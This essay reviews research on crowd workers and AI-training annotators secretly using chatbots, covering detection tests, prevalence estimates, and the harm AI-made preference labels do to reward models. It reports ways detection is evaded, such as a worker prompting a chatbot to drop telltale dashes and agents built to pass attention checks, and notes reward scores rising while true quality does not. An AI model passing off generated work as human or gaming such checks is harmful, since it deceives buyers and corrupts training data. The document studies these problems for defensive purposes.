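Zhang and colleagues doubt that such an agent would be worth using, because each run cost $6.23 and the survey paid $1. Their argument is weaker for annotation, where advertised pay is higher. People took 8.2 minutes to complete the survey, so the agent cost about $46 per hour of human work it replaced. The median advertised rate for AI training work is slightly higher than that, and some lawyers are offered far more.

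These tests also work best against agents that work without human help. When a person helped the commercial agent Atlas, the detection rate fell to 67%, although a flaw in the survey's design may explain part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use AI only to improve their own answers. An annotator who asks a chatbot which draft is better and then enters the choice by hand is closer to that case than to an agent.

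### Typing logs and self-report

A log can record keystrokes, pasted text, cursor movements and switches to another window. Zhang and colleagues found that checking typing patterns was the most effective of their tests. It flagged none of the 211 people, and it caught every AI agent that worked without human help except the one whose builder knew the tests.

Logs are harder to interpret when a person is at the keyboard. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some of their answers had obviously come from a model, but people also copy unfamiliar words to look them up, or paste answers they drafted in another program.

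For the main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added several other checks, which flagged between 0.2% and 4.7% of participants. The checks often flagged different people. Of the 16 participants who followed a hidden instruction, only two had a suspicious reCAPTCHA score. A few participants who passed these checks gave identical, nonsensical answers.

Speed is also a poor guide to AI use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), suspected AI users took longer than everyone else, if anything. A log covers only the computer it runs on. When an annotator compares responses, the log records little more than a pause and a click, and the annotator might spend the pause consulting a model on another device.

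Asking people whether they used AI is easy, but those who did can easily lie. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 participants on Prolific admitted to using AI, although the logs contained evidence that a few had, and the question included a promise that the answer would not affect their pay. Annotators have more reason to lie, because vendors have fired people for using AI. Admissions can also be wrong, since someone clicking at random will sometimes click "yes".

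### Why a click defeats text detectors

A classifier can find a style in a 500-word critique because the text contains hundreds of choices about words and sentence structure, whereas a preference label records only one choice between two answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that multiple-choice labels in general lack the textual features that detectors need.

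Suppose that 5% of annotators use an AI model that always chooses A, and that 70% of careful annotators also choose A. When an annotator chooses A, the probability that they used the model rises from 5% to 7%. No classifier can improve on that estimate using the choice alone.

A written explanation doesn't reliably show whether an annotator chose the preference label themselves. An annotator can let a model choose and then write the explanation in their own words, which a text classifier would correctly pass as human. Another might choose carefully but ask a model to write up the reasons, and the classifier would flag the explanation even though the label is genuine.

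AI use is easier to detect from a group of labels than from a single one. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, built a detector that looks for known biases of AI judges, such as favoring longer or more complex answers. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of AI labels a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. On preference labels, ordinary text classifiers scored 50% to 55%, which is close to guessing. The new detector scored 64% with one label and 85% with 16 from the same source.

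Those 16 labels were either all human or all AI, while a real annotator might use a model only for the difficult comparisons. Mixing the work of several AI models also made detection harder, lowering the F1 score on a data set of ratings from 99.8% to 66.9%. Models that people rated highly in public comparisons were harder to detect, presumably because their choices are more like people's. This method may therefore become less accurate as models improve.

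Buyers can choose the rating scale, which affects how well AI use can be detected. When Li and colleagues reduced a scale with several strengths of preference to a choice between two answers, F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. Developers usually make the same reduction before training, so they would do better to check for AI use before reducing the ratings. Another detection method scores annotators by how their answers relate to other annotators' answers and to a model's.

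### From flagged share to true share

A buyer who wants to know how common AI use is can correct for a detector's mistakes without knowing which flags are wrong. The flagged share is made up of AI users the detector caught and honest annotators it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate)/(detection rate − false positive rate)

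If a detector flags 10% of annotators, and it catches 80% of those who use AI but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the true share of AI users is (10% − 5%)/(80% − 5%), or about 6.7%.

The accuracy of the result depends on the two error rates. The true share is 10.3% if the false positive rate is 2%, but only 2.8% if it is 8%. If the detector catches only 40% of AI users, perhaps because most of them edit the model's text, the result rises to 14.3%. Buyers rarely know these rates precisely. For example, the 2.4% that Zhang and colleagues measured is five people out of 211, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 5%.

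If the 10% comes from 20 flags among 200 annotators, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The formula can also give a negative number, usually because the true share is small or because the false positive rate was measured on people unlike the buyer's annotators.

A buyer who skips the correction could start a lemons problem where there was none. Reviewers as error-prone as Fiedler and Döpke's lecturers would flag 36% of the work even if nobody used AI. If the buyer in the earlier example concluded from those flags that only 64% of batches were careful, they would pay at most $10.68 a batch. Annotators whose careful work costs $12 would then leave.

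### When a flag becomes an accusation

The correction works for a group, but a buyer can't use it to determine whether a particular flagged annotator used AI. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 annotators use AI. The same detector, with its 80% detection rate and 5% false positive rate, flags 40 of the 50 and about 48 of the 950 honest annotators, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. This base-rate problem arises because honest annotators far outnumber those who use AI, so even a small error rate produces many false accusations. If half of the annotators used AI, 94% of the detector's flags would be correct.

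The next table applies error rates from the studies above to the same 1,000 annotators, with one check each.

| Check | Measured by | AI users flagged | Honest annotators flagged | Accusations that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram, ordinary AI text | Epoch AI | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Originality.ai, AI text imitating an author | Epoch AI | 41 | 36 | 53% |
| University lecturers | Fiedler and Döpke | 29 | 342 | 8% |
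| Attention checks, AI agents | Gordon | 16 | 133 | 11% |
| Five best tests, unassisted commercial agents | Zhang and colleagues | 50 | 23 | 69% |
| Five best tests, Atlas with human help | Zhang and colleagues | 33 | 23 | 59% |

Checking more texts from the same person can raise the chance of a false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the false positive rate was higher per applicant than per essay, because applicants submit several essays. With a false positive rate of 1% per text and independent errors, an honest annotator who submits 20 texts has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

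Requiring two flags from separate checks has the opposite effect. If both checks have the error rates in the example and make independent mistakes, the buyer accuses only two or three honest annotators and still catches 32 of the 50 AI users. In practice the mistakes may not be independent, because formal English that triggers one classifier may well trigger another.

False accusations also make careful work less profitable. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example pays $12 for a batch but nothing if the detector flags it. A careful annotator has a 5% chance of losing the $12, so their average profit falls from $2 a batch to $1.40. An AI user's average profit also falls to $1.40, from $11, so annotators have no financial reason to choose careful work over AI use. If the buyer relied on readers as inaccurate as the lecturers, a careful annotator would lose $2.32 a batch on average, while an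 AI user would make $4.16.

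## How much paid work is done by AI

Estimates of how much paid online work people hand to AI range from under 1% to 84%. They vary largely because researchers count different things, and people paste in a paragraph from ChatGPT far more often than they let a program do a whole task alone. All the estimates come from writing tasks and surveys on crowd-work sites. There seems to be no published estimate for the preference labels that vendors sell to AI developers. The evidence about those labels consists of interviews and leaked instructions.

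### Summaries of medical research

Six months after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured AI use on Mechanical Turk. They paid workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words, a task that is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from 128 summaries of the same abstracts collected in a study that predated ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new summaries submitted by 44 workers.

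The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. The study's headline range of 33% to 46% reflects only that choice of threshold. With sampling error included, the true share could be from 20% to 61%.

Records of what the workers typed and pasted support the classifier's results. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the classifier labeled all five summaries as human-written. Another 13 summaries contained pasted text but had little in common with the abstract, which suggests that the pasted text came from somewhere else. The classifier labeled ten of those as AI-generated.

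*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task a month later on Prolific, without telling the 168 participants whether they could use AI. The classifier flagged 33% of the summaries, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate to 35%, plus or minus about eight points. Roughly a third of people on either platform seem to have used AI for this task in mid-2023.

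The $1 task took an estimated four minutes, which works out at $15 an hour. A worker who used ChatGPT to finish in one minute would have earned $60 an hour.

### Asking people not to use AI

Later in July 2023 the researchers tested whether they could prevent AI use among 720 people on Prolific. They combined three kinds of request with three kinds of obstacle, which made nine groups of about 80 people each. The table gives the share of AI-made summaries in each group, estimated from the classifier's scores.

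| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use from 27.6% to about 16%. On average across the groups, each obstacle lowered estimated AI use by seven or eight percentage points, and the direct request lowered it by six. Asking people to use their own words made no clear difference. Showing the text as an image would probably reduce AI use less today, since people can now give a chatbot a screenshot.

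The researchers also asked participants whether they had used ChatGPT. Among people who faced no obstacle, the direct request cut the share who said yes from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request seems to have reduced admitted use more than actual use. Of 31 workers with strong evidence against them, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it.

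People who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task, and younger people were somewhat more likely to use it than older ones. Knowing that researchers were tracking ChatGPT use on such platforms made no significant difference. If habit matters that much, chatbot use on the same task may be higher now than in 2023, because far more people use chatbots.

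### Better summaries, but more alike

The AI-made summaries scored higher than the human ones, unlike the lemons in Akerlof's market, which are worse than the other cars. Veselovsky and colleagues scored each summary by the share of the abstract's essential keywords it kept, a measure that had closely tracked people's judgements of quality in the earlier study. Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-made kept 40.1% of the keywords, compared with 31.2% for those it labelled as human.

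A buyer who paid a bonus for keywords would therefore have paid more of it to AI users. But the task came from research into how information gets lost when people pass a message along, and AI-written summaries would have been useless for that research, however many keywords they kept.

The AI-made summaries were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1% for the human ones. A buyer who reads one summary at a time can't see this defect.

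The keyword comparison sets AI users against everyone else, including people who rushed, so it doesn't show how AI compares with careful work. Preventing AI use may also make summaries worse. Among summaries that the classifier labelled as human, those by people who had received the direct request kept 6.2% fewer keywords, possibly because people who would otherwise have used AI wrote poor summaries themselves.

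### Surveys on two platforms

More recent studies have looked mainly at surveys. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin asked 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy. They counted someone as an AI user if AI had helped compose at least one written answer or tidy its grammar. They took it as evidence of AI use if a participant had copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, had pasted something for every open question, or had admitted using AI.

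In the basic five-minute version of the survey, this method flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). With samples this small, the true figures could be from about 3% to 19% on Prolific and 71% to 92% on Mechanical Turk, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

Both groups lived in the United States, received $1.25 and had approval ratings above 98%, so neither pay nor approval rating can explain the gap.

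Careful workers seem to have left Mechanical Turk by 2025. Concerns about its data began years before ChatGPT, and Xu and Malkin note that many academic researchers have moved to platforms such as Prolific. If the buyers who care most about quality leave, careful workers have a reason to follow them.

Another possible explanation is that a few operators were running many accounts, since 20 of the 49 participants on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses and none on Prolific did. An influx of such accounts would raise the share of AI use even if no careful worker left. The two processes can also reinforce each other, as in the earlier example where 15 newcomers drove out 75 careful annotators. Telling them apart would require tracking the same workers over time.

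Estimates of AI use on Prolific dropped from a third in 2023 to 8% in 2025, but the studies used different tasks and detection methods, so the drop doesn't show that use fell. Summarising a medical abstract is harder than giving an opinion about drones, so people have more reason to use AI for it. Xu and Malkin relied mostly on detecting copying and pasting, which misses anyone who retypes an answer. In the 2023 experiment, a strict count based on implausibly fast work and pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page put AI use in the unrestricted group at 10.9%, compared with 27.6% using the classifier.

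Other estimates that Xu and Malkin collect are closer to the 2023 figures. In one online survey, 34% of participants said they had used AI. Stafford and colleagues identified about 21% of focus-group participants as possible AI users from the similarity of their texts. Another group of researchers estimated that AI produced roughly 30% of open-ended survey answers.

### What the AI users wrote and clicked

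Xu and Malkin asked participants, "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, and Alan Turing came up six times. The other 153 participants were more likely to name a relative, a friend or a performer such as Taylor Swift, and only one of them chose a scientist.

The question has no right answer, so a reviewer could not have marked any of these replies wrong, but they would still have misled anyone who wanted to know whom people admire. The same problem arose with a question closer to the survey's purpose, about how drone operators should handle personal data. Unaided participants asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often as suspected AI users did.

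There is also some indirect evidence in the survey about clicks, which matter more than written answers for preference labels. One multiple-choice question tested whether participants had understood a short explanation. Among suspected AI users, 67% answered correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else. Yet ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly when the researchers tried them. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention.

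If annotators behave in the same way, an AI-written critique may come with a preference label that is only a guess. This would add noise to the labels, rather than a bias shared by everyone who uses the same model. But the evidence for this is thin, because 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the 153 other participants. The difference in comprehension could therefore reflect the platform as much as AI use.

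### Less AI use, but not better data

Xu and Malkin also disabled copying and pasting for a separate group of 51 people on Mechanical Turk. They estimate that at least 27.5% of this group used AI, compared with 83.7% of the unrestricted group. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the restriction also removed the main evidence of AI use, and the researchers had to judge each response by hand.

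Even with the restriction, 15 people (29%) gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation, or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Another seven left no record of their typing, which suggests that they had tampered with the survey's code. If workers don't want to do the task, a buyer who stops them from using AI may simply get bad human work.

On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked another group of 50 to promise not to use AI, and found no suspected users among them. The unrestricted group had only four, so the difference could easily be chance. Doubling the length of the survey, with pay to match, did not increase AI use, with one person out of 50 flagged.

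Rilla and colleagues report a much higher figure for Prolific, where 45% of participants in their pilot copied or pasted something. They offer this as an illustration of the problem, not as a new finding. Their introduction refers to evident AI involvement in "up to 45%" of submissions, but the pilot seems to have counted everyone who copied or pasted for any reason, so the figure is best read as an upper bound on AI use that involves pasting.

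The 2023 Prolific study gives a rough idea of how far below that bound the true share might be. Its classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text. If 45% of participants copied or pasted, the same rate would mean that about 25% pasted from AI. The true share could be lower, because survey answers are usually easier to write than summaries of medical research.

### Surveys that programs complete

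The lowest estimate comes from a study that Prolific funded and published as a preprint in April 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers collected about 4,800 survey responses through 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not human. They also collected 400 responses through Mechanical Turk and flagged about 16%.

The study used Prolific's own detection tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, concludes that AI agents are rare on the platforms that researchers use.

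Sean Westwood, who built the survey agent that passed almost every attention check, declined an invitation to work on the study. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result, and that nobody outside the company can verify it because Prolific hasn't released the tool to other researchers. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it.

The objection matters mainly because the tool might miss AI responses. The tool flags fewer than 1% of responses, so false accusations can't be hiding a large problem. But its perfect score in the trial came from testing it on four commercial products and an agent that Prolific had made itself, which is weak evidence that it would catch agents that outsiders build to escape detection. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, so its sample favours honest participants.

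Commercial agents may also be rare because some refuse the work. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin ran three of them on their drone survey, 90 times each. Google's Gemini refused every time, citing the consent form's call for human answers. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 runs of the basic survey but none of the 30 runs of a version that asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed 21 of 30 basic runs and 7 of 30 with that request.

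Telling the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish the basic survey. A chatbot has less reason to refuse an annotator who pastes in two drafts and asks which is better, because it can't tell from the question that somebody is paying for a human opinion.

### Why 16% and 84% can both be right

The two figures for Mechanical Turk measure different things. Prolific's study looked for surveys that a program had completed. Xu and Malkin looked for people who used AI to help with at least one written answer, and they don't believe any of their participants used an agent. Someone who reads a question, pastes it into ChatGPT and pastes back the reply would count as an AI user for Xu and Malkin but might well pass Prolific's test.

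Suppose 100 people on Mechanical Turk take a survey. Sixteen run a program that fills it in, and another 68 paste in at least one AI-written answer. A test for programs would give 16% and a test for any AI help would give 84%, and both would be correct. The real studies also used different surveys and took place months apart, so their results wouldn't match exactly even if they had counted the same thing.

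The 16% may not involve much AI. The flagged responses showed poor comprehension and contradicted themselves, while three chatbots that Gordon's team tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon therefore thinks the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts that fill in forms without interpreting the questions.

The broader count is more relevant to buyers of human feedback, because a label that an annotator copies from a chatbot adds as little human information as one that an agent enters.

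The next table applies these estimates to the earlier example, in which a careful batch is worth $15 to the buyer and costs the annotator $10, and an AI-made batch is worth $3. It assumes each share of AI use applies to batches of comparisons, although none of the studies examined such batches.

| Source | Platform and date | What counts as AI use | Share | Most the buyer would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
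| Veselovsky and colleagues, lower estimate | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | AI-made summary | 33% | $11.04 |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, upper estimate | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | AI-made summary | 46% | $9.48 |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | AI-made summary | 33% | $11.04 |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, mid-2025 | Any AI-assisted written answer | 8% | $14.04 |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, mid-2025 | Any AI-assisted written answer | 84% | $4.92 |
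| Prolific's study, in Retraction Watch | 12 companies, 2026 | Survey completed by a program | Under 1% | Over $14.88 |
| Prolific's study, in Retraction Watch | Mechanical Turk, 2026 | Survey completed by a program | 16% | $13.08 |

In the first study of Mechanical Turk, estimated AI use ranges from 8% to 84%, depending on the classifier's threshold. At 8%, the price stays well above $10 and the market survives, but at 84% the price falls below $10, careful annotators leave, and the market collapses. A buyer who knows only this range can't tell whether there is a lemons problem.

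### People who train AI models

The closest evidence on preference labels is Cox's September 2026 report that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said that people use it "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Contractors post suspicious work in Slack channels and ask colleagues whether AI wrote it, and one of them told Cox that "usually the answer is yes".

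A contractor who had used AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said they needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. It did not say how many people it has removed.

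Even an exact number of dismissals would not be enough to work out how many people use AI, because that also depends on the share who are caught. Suppose a project with 10,000 contractors had dismissed 100 of them, all of whom had used AI. That would mean 2% of contractors used AI if reviewers caught half of those who did, but 20% if they caught one in twenty.

Some of the people dismissed may also be innocent. Under instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other detection tool, because such tools "are not reliable", and must judge the overall pattern of a person's work. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very quick completion. Those signs can mislead, and suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey were no faster than anyone else. Reviewers are also told not to explain their suspicions, because that would teach AI users what to hide, so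 honest contractors who are flagged would find it hard to defend themselves.

A New Scientist investigation published by early July 2026 described similar behaviour. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), a summary of the investigation for an Albanian technology site, says that many of the people paid to train the most advanced models were using chatbots such as ChatGPT for the work, against company rules.

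In interview excerpts quoted in an online forum thread started by Infrapink, a worker whom New Scientist calls Alice said they felt no guilt about using ChatGPT for training tasks. Alice found it easy to avoid getting caught by telling the chatbot to drop habits such as overusing dashes. "It's only the sloppiest of users that get caught," Alice said. If so, dismissals mostly remove careless AI users and leave skilled ones in place.

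A second worker, called Bob, secretly used AI for training tasks on the platform Outlier. Outlier then promoted Bob to a leadership role that included catching other workers who used AI. One promotion proves little, but it is what you would expect if AI-made work scores well on a platform's checks.

Bob looked for chatbots in screenshots that monitoring software took of workers' desktops at random intervals. This method would miss a chatbot on another device. Bob said that managers wavered between mild tolerance of AI use and an outright ban. A buyer who relies on a vendor's written rules may therefore get much less enforcement than those rules suggest.

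These accounts show that contractors use AI on real training projects and that vendors know about it. They can't show how common this is, because reporters looking into AI use seek out people who have used it or seen it used, rather than contractors who work unaided.

### Why preference labels could be different

Neither investigation separates preference labels from the written critiques that often accompany them. OpenAI's reviewers look mostly for signs in the writing, so dismissals could fall even as AI-made labels became more common.

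Annotators have at least as much temptation to cheat on comparisons as on summaries. Suppose an annotator earns $1 for comparing two 500-word answers. Reading both at 250 words a minute takes about four minutes, so the annotator earns $15 an hour. Asking a chatbot might take one minute, which raises the rate to $60 an hour. Guessing takes perhaps ten seconds, which raises it to $360. An annotator on an hourly wage gains less from speed but still saves the effort of reading.

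On these numbers, an annotator who cares only about money and faces no checks would guess rather than use AI. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random. An annotator can't produce a summary by guessing, so one who won't write it has to get the text from somewhere. Rates of AI use in writing tasks might therefore overstate AI use in comparisons and understate the share of comparisons that nobody has read.

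A vendor that dismisses workers for low agreement gives those who guess a reason to switch to AI, because copying a model whose choices tend to match the majority's produces higher agreement than guessing does. The vendor's agreement figures would then improve, even though the labels still contained no human judgement.

Vendors have some advantages over crowd-work sites, since they can ban people from later projects and many of their annotators are professionals with a reputation to protect. Participants in the 2023 experiments faced no comparable penalty. But chatbots were much weaker then, and fewer people were used to them. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, so neither the 8% on Prolific nor the 84% on Mechanical Turk is a safe guess for a vendor's project.

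A study of preference labels would also have to account for each project's rules, because some buyers may allow AI help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preference data for training reward models, the guidelines for human annotators included passages about using language models. The researchers removed those passages before giving the guidelines to AI judges. Counting every label that involved AI would combine help the buyer allowed with help annotators concealed, and only concealed help can create a lemons problem.

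## What AI-made labels do to a reward model

A reward model learns to predict the choices in its training data, whoever made them. If annotators let an AI model make some of those choices, the reward model learns a blend of human and AI preferences. The harm depends on how many labels are AI-made and how often the AI model disagrees with people.

### The blend

Suppose a share a of the labels on a comparison are AI-made. The share of labels that favor answer A is then:

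recorded share = (1 − a) × human share + a × AI share

Suppose 65% of people prefer answer A, which is short and to the point, to a longer answer B. The AI model that annotators use is biased toward long answers and picks A only 10% of the time. If a is the share of labels made by AI, then A is preferred in (1 − a) × 65% + a × 10% of the labels, which equals 50% when a is 15/55, or about 27%. Above that share, most labels favor B, and a reward model that fits them gives B the higher score.

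Annotators who click at random pick A half the time, so they pull the recorded share towards 50% but can't push it below that as long as some careful labels remain. The table compares the two cases using the reward gap from the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Share of careful labels replaced | A's recorded share, AI-made | Reward gap, AI-made | A's recorded share, random | Reward gap, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
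| 0% | 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 59.5% | 0.38 | 63.5% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 54% | 0.16 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 48.5% | −0.06 | 60.5% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 | 57.5% | 0.30 |

If most people prefer A, the result reverses when the fraction of AI-made labels exceeds (human share − 50%)/(human share − AI share), where the shares are how often people and the AI model pick A. Close comparisons therefore flip first. If the AI model picks A 10% of the time, the fraction must exceed about 11% when 55% of people prefer A, and 50% when 90% do. If the AI model also picks A more than half the time, AI-made labels can't reverse the result.

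The result in the example would flip if about a third of preference labels were AI-made, as summaries on Prolific were in 2023, but not if the rate were the 8% found in the 2025 survey.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting behaviour. In theory, the optimal model under that penalty multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to write A or B. It ends up writing A 99.8% of the time with clean labels, 98.6% with 30% random labels, and 35% with 30% AI-made labels.

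A real reward model learns patterns that hold across thousands of prompts, not each comparison separately, so careful labels elsewhere can partly offset the error. But this can also spread the error. If the model learns "longer is better" from contaminated comparisons, it will apply that rule to prompts on which nobody used AI.

### Why buying more labels doesn't help

A buyer with unreliable labels would normally buy more of them, but in the example, doing so makes the buyer more certain of the wrong answer if 30% of the labels are AI-made. The majority then favors the wrong answer 62% of the time with 101 labels and 99.9% of the time with 10,001. If 30% are random instead, the majority of 101 labels favors A 98% of the time.

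Random mistakes cancel out, but mistakes that annotators copy from the same AI model don't. Copied mistakes might cancel out if annotators used models that erred in different ways, but models seem to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer more often if they share a developer or architecture, or if they are more accurate. More accurate models could therefore make annotators' remaining mistakes more alike.

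*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. With so many shared errors, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

The 87% may not carry over to preference comparisons, because many of them, unlike legal questions, have no right answer. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in grading against written criteria, where two kinds of AI judge from different vendors tended to make the same mistakes.

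### Experiments with wrong labels

Most experiments on bad preference labels have used random errors. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a large reward model and treated its judgements as correct. They used it to label pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, and trained a smaller language model on the result. They measured how often the large reward model preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

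When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong.

That is more reassuring about careless annotators than it sounds, because a random click is right half the time. If all the other labels were correct, 90% of labels would have to be random for 45% to be wrong.

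Gao and colleagues also concluded that the type of error mattered little. But they tested only errors with no consistent direction: labels flipped at a fixed rate, labels flipped more often on close comparisons, and random noise in the scores. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover annotators who all copy from models with the same bias.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) calculated that if each label has a probability ε of being randomly flipped, their method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to do as well as it would with clean data. When a fifth of annotators guess, ε is 10% and the buyer needs 56% more labels. When half of them guess, the buyer needs four times as many labels as with clean data.

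The method adjusts the training formula for the expected rate of flipped labels. In one test, a model learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped. Ordinary direct preference optimization reached an average score of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels.

This correction assumes that every comparison has the same chance of a flip. Suppose a buyer sees A win 48.5% of the labels in the example and wrongly believes 30% of annotators are guessing. The correction gives 47.9%, which is slightly further from the true 65% than the uncorrected figure. To recover 65%, the buyer must subtract the AI model's own choices: (48.5% − 30% × 10%)/70%. That requires knowing which AI model the annotators used and how often. A buyer who thinks 20% of the labels are AI-made gets 58%.

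Later work has relaxed the assumption. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip depend on the two answers, which is closer to how an AI model that favors certain kinds of answers would label them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested both random and systematic errors in graded labels. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models on which guessing scores 0.5, its model scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half, and 0.532 with all.

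Systematic errors in how annotators used the rating scale did almost no harm. But such errors are much milder than preferring the wrong answer, because a consistently generous grader still puts the better answer first.

In the most relevant of these experiments, reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the pairs in a public set of human preferences and trained two reward models on the results. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels in the training data were wrong for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one. With 10% of labels swapped, the share of comparisons the reward model got right fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a buyer could easily miss.

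Wu also compared two ways of reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the labels on the clearest comparisons left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing them on the closest ones nearly destroyed it. This is worrying if annotators turn to a chatbot for hard comparisons. The damage should be smaller than in Wu's test, though, because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group and a chatbot would get many of those comparisons right.

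In a further test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. A reward model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random. Yet the scores it gave its picks rose as it chose from more answers, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. Reward models trained on noisier labels also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

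### When the buyer knows which labels are AI-made

Developers also mix human and AI labels on purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes an early system that used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Developers who do this know which labels came from which source and can correct for the difference.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct for bias in AI labels by also getting an AI label for every comparison that people have labelled. They estimate the AI model's bias from the difference between the two sets of labels, then subtract it when training on the much larger set of AI labels. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, their methods did better than pooling the human and AI labels. They warn that adding a few human labels to a large AI-labelled set does not generally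 correct the bias and may reinforce it. A buyer who doesn't know which labels are AI-made can't compare the two sets to estimate the bias, and has only the pooled data.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows when AI labels are worth using despite their bias. The expected squared error from n human labels is about σ²/n, where σ² measures how much individual labels vary. For N AI labels it is about B² + σ²/N, where B is the AI model's bias and σ² now measures the variation in AI labels. Buying more AI labels reduces σ²/N but does not reduce B².

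For a single comparison on which 65% of people prefer A, σ² is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. If the AI model's share is off by two percentage points, a buyer needs 569 human labels to get a more accurate estimate than an unlimited supply of AI labels would give. If it is off by ten points, 23 are enough. In the running example it is off by 55 points, and a single human label is more accurate on average than any number of AI labels.

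Frankel and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models. Their method adjusts the weight on each source of labels during training. It put almost all the weight on AI labels when those were accurate and settled on a mixture of sources when the AI labels were biased.

Undisclosed AI use undermines this kind of correction. Suppose the buyer runs the same AI model that the annotators are secretly using, and 30% of the "human" labels are copies of its choices. The buyer measures the human preference for A as 48.5% instead of 65%, and so estimates the AI model's bias as 38.5 points instead of 55. After the correction, 16.5 points of bias remain, which is 30% of the original. In general, the share of the bias that remains equals the share of "human" labels that are AI-made.

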